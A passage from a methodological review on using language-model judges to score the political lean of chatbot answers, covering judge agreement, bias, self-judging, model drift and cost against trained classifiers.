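Each comparison stays within one person and one question, so a judge that places every answer half a point too far left doesn't change the result. The judges' errors matter only if they differ between the two settings. This could happen if a personalised answer mentions the user's church or trade union, for example, because a judge might treat that detail as partisan. The detail would also reveal that the answer had used memory. With an effect of 0.1 points, even a slight bias of this kind would matter, and both judges could share it. To test for it, people could rate a random sample of answers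 with such details removed.

### When several judges agree with each other

Using a panel of judge models protects against the quirks of any one model, but agreement within the panel does not measure accuracy. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* tested whether 13 models adapt their political answers to what a user reveals. It averaged the scores of three judges, which each rated every answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

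When the prompt contained nothing about the user, the judges ranked the answers almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.91 between any two judges. They agreed less about how far an answer moved when the user revealed both an identity and an opinion, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.76. This drop is expected because a shift is the difference between two scores, so it contains the errors of both. Taking the difference also largely removes the obvious contrasts between left-wing and right-wing answers that make agreement easy.

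For the human check, three volunteers rated 100 answers from this harder condition. Their average rating had a correlation of 0.626 with the judges' average, so each accounts for about 39% of the variation in the other. How good this is depends on how well the volunteers agreed with each other, which the account of the check doesn't include.

A correlation also can't show whether the judges' scores are too extreme, because doubling every score would leave it unchanged. One published example suggests they might be. A user described as a religious conservative complains about air-quality rules, and Llama 3.3 replies that such rules are well-intentioned but can burden small businesses and families, then suggests a balance between the environment and the local economy. The judges' scores for this reply averaged +8.5, in the band for answers that explicitly prioritise right-leaning values. Many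 readers would place it much closer to the middle.

The study reports shifts instead of absolute positions, on the assumption that any bias in the judges is about the same in every condition. Reporting shifts would cancel a constant error, as in the Princeton study, but not a tendency to exaggerate, which makes every shift too large.

### The judge's own politics

Most studies find that language models lean left, so a model used as a judge might treat left-wing arguments as neutral common sense. *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance* (Ng, Cruickshank and Lee, 2024) tested a related possibility, that models recognise left-leaning stances more accurately than right-leaning ones. The study covered models including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, with four prompts each, on one set of news articles and two sets of tweets.

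The models classified left-leaning stances more accurately in the news articles and in tweets about the 2016 presidential candidates, but right-leaning stances more accurately in tweets about five topics, such as abortion and feminism. The differences between models were not statistically significant. Asking a model to consider the text's political bias first didn't remove the gap in accuracy between left- and right-leaning stances.

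A political lean in the judges should have affected their accuracy in the same direction each time, so the texts themselves probably explain much of the difference. In the tweets about five topics, every right-leaning stance was "against" something and every left-leaning one was "for" something. A model that is better at recognising opposition would therefore appear better at recognising right-leaning stances. The study shows that a judge's accuracy can differ by political side, which is enough to distort a score, but it doesn't show that a political lean in the judge is the cause.

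A judge's scores can also depend on who seems to be writing. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, compared the recall of five models on texts that took the same stance but differed in dialect or readability. The models tended to associate simple language with support for legalising marijuana, and African American English with opposition to Donald Trump, though the dialect effects were small. Readability could also shift the opinion scores of chatbots, since they differ in how simply they write and each writes more simply when a user asks it to.

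All of these judges are several generations old. Current ones make fewer mistakes, but the only way to find out whether the remaining mistakes favour one side is to measure recall separately on the left-leaning and right-leaning responses in the gold standard. With 100 responses on each side and a recall of around 85%, the difference in recall has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

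Some studies add a further risk by having models judge their own outputs. *IssueBench* used Llama 3.1 70B as its judge and also evaluated it as one of ten models. The sycophancy study evaluated 13 models, including two of its three judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 31B. If the panel has other judges, recalculating each model's score without its own labels would show whether self-judging affects the results. A study with a single judge needs human labels for this comparison.

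### Judges that change

A trained classifier saved as a file will give the same labels next year, but a company can change a language model judge that runs on its servers without notice. Kulp (2025) describes an MIT project that put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily before the 2024 American election, and found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time. The project was evaluating these models, not using them as judges, but companies serve judges in the same way.

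Some model names, such as "GPT Chat Latest", can point to a different version later. Bruinsma and colleagues used some of these names, so they recorded the date and returned identifier of every response. ChatGPT-4o-latest, one of the two best judges for *IssueBench*, has the same kind of name. Röttger and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 70B, which scored about 0.05 lower in macro F1 than the newest judges, but anybody can download and keep its weights, so other researchers can run the same judge again. Its labels can still vary slightly because they ran it at a temperature of 1, which makes the model pick its words partly at random. A temperature of 0 removes most of this variation.

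Hosted models can also fail without returning an error message. In the Swedish study, 1,720 of DeepSeek's 24,717 responses (7%) were blank, and the researchers discovered this only in a later audit. A judge that failed at the same rate would bias the score if it returned blanks more often for long or hedged texts.

Running the same 500 labelled responses from the gold standard through the judge at the start and end of each study shows whether the judge's labels have changed. This costs well under a dollar with an inexpensive model.

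### What each method costs

The *IssueBench* instructions are about 380 words long, or roughly 500 tokens. A response of the same length brings the input to about 1,000 tokens. At the Gemini 3 Flash price used earlier, $0.50 per million tokens, labelling 1,000 responses costs about $0.50, as long as the judge outputs only a label, without reasoning first.

A small classifier costs more at the start and almost nothing afterwards. Labelling 1,320 training examples, as Faulborn and colleagues did, takes one annotator 44 hours, or $660 at $15 an hour. On the kind of graphics card they used, a model of that size should be able to score a million responses in less than a day, for around $10 of rented computing. That last figure is a rough estimate. The gold standard adds the same amount to both methods, so the table leaves it out:

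| Responses to score | Prompted judge | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5 | $660 |
| 148,000 (the Swedish study) | $74 | $661 |
| 1 million | $500 | $670 |
| 25.8 million (*IssueBench*) | $12,900 | $918 |

The two methods cost the same at about 1.35 million responses. If the judge is ten times as expensive, because it is a stronger model or reasons before answering, the trained classifier becomes cheaper at around 130,000. If the classifier needs fresh labels for each new language or topic, the break-even point rises. Running an open model still means paying for hardware. Röttger and colleagues ran their judge on a cluster of 128 AI accelerators, with computing time provided by Intel.

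### Direct comparisons

Ng and colleagues also compared their prompted models with the trained classifiers that the creators of each dataset had published. The table shows F1 scores. The middle column is the average over the prompted models with whichever prompt worked best:

| Texts | Trained classifier | Prompted models, average | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
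| Tweets on five topics | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Tweets on 2016 candidates | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The last row leaves out GPT-3.5 because its four scores there are identical to those in the row above, which looks like a copying error. A typical prompted model scored about the same as the trained classifier, and the best one scored clearly higher. But that was the best of about 30 combinations of model and prompt, all compared on the test data. The trained classifiers date from 2016 to 2019 and the prompted models from around 2023, so both are now out of date.

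The more recent results described earlier favour large prompted models for difficult stance tasks (Griswold and colleagues on tweets, Puschmann and Meyer on climate news). The results on values were more mixed.

These studies all used texts written by people, except for some of the work on values. Faulborn and colleagues' macro F1 of 0.93 on chatbot responses can't be compared directly with the 0.77 for *IssueBench*, because it covers four labels instead of six and only the responses above their confidence threshold. The merged *IssueBench* figure of 0.88 still covers every response. A fair comparison would be easy, since Röttger and colleagues have published their annotations. Somebody could train a small classifier on the 900 final responses and compare it with current judges on the 500 pilot responses.

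### Choosing between them

For a study with many issues and up to a few hundred thousand responses, a prompted judge is usually the better choice. It needs no training labels for each issue, and the researcher can refine the definition of "neutral" in an afternoon. The money saved is best spent on the gold standard, because prompted judges also failed on the new topics, languages and writing styles described earlier. With 212 issues, 500 labels would not reveal that a judge scores responses wrongly on ten of them.

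Training a small classifier makes most sense when a project has millions of responses on a fixed set of issues, or plans to score new models every month for years with the same instrument. It also helps with private material. The Princeton researchers had to let participants hide parts of their answers and remove sensitive details automatically before sharing. Running a classifier on the researchers' own computer avoids sending such texts to another company. An open-weight judge has the same advantage but needs far more hardware.

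A judge can write training labels for a small classifier and also label the responses on which that classifier has low confidence. If a third of the responses fell below the confidence threshold, as in Faulborn and colleagues' study, this would add about $170 to the cost of scoring a million responses at the price above. In that study, it would have removed one of the main doubts about the score.
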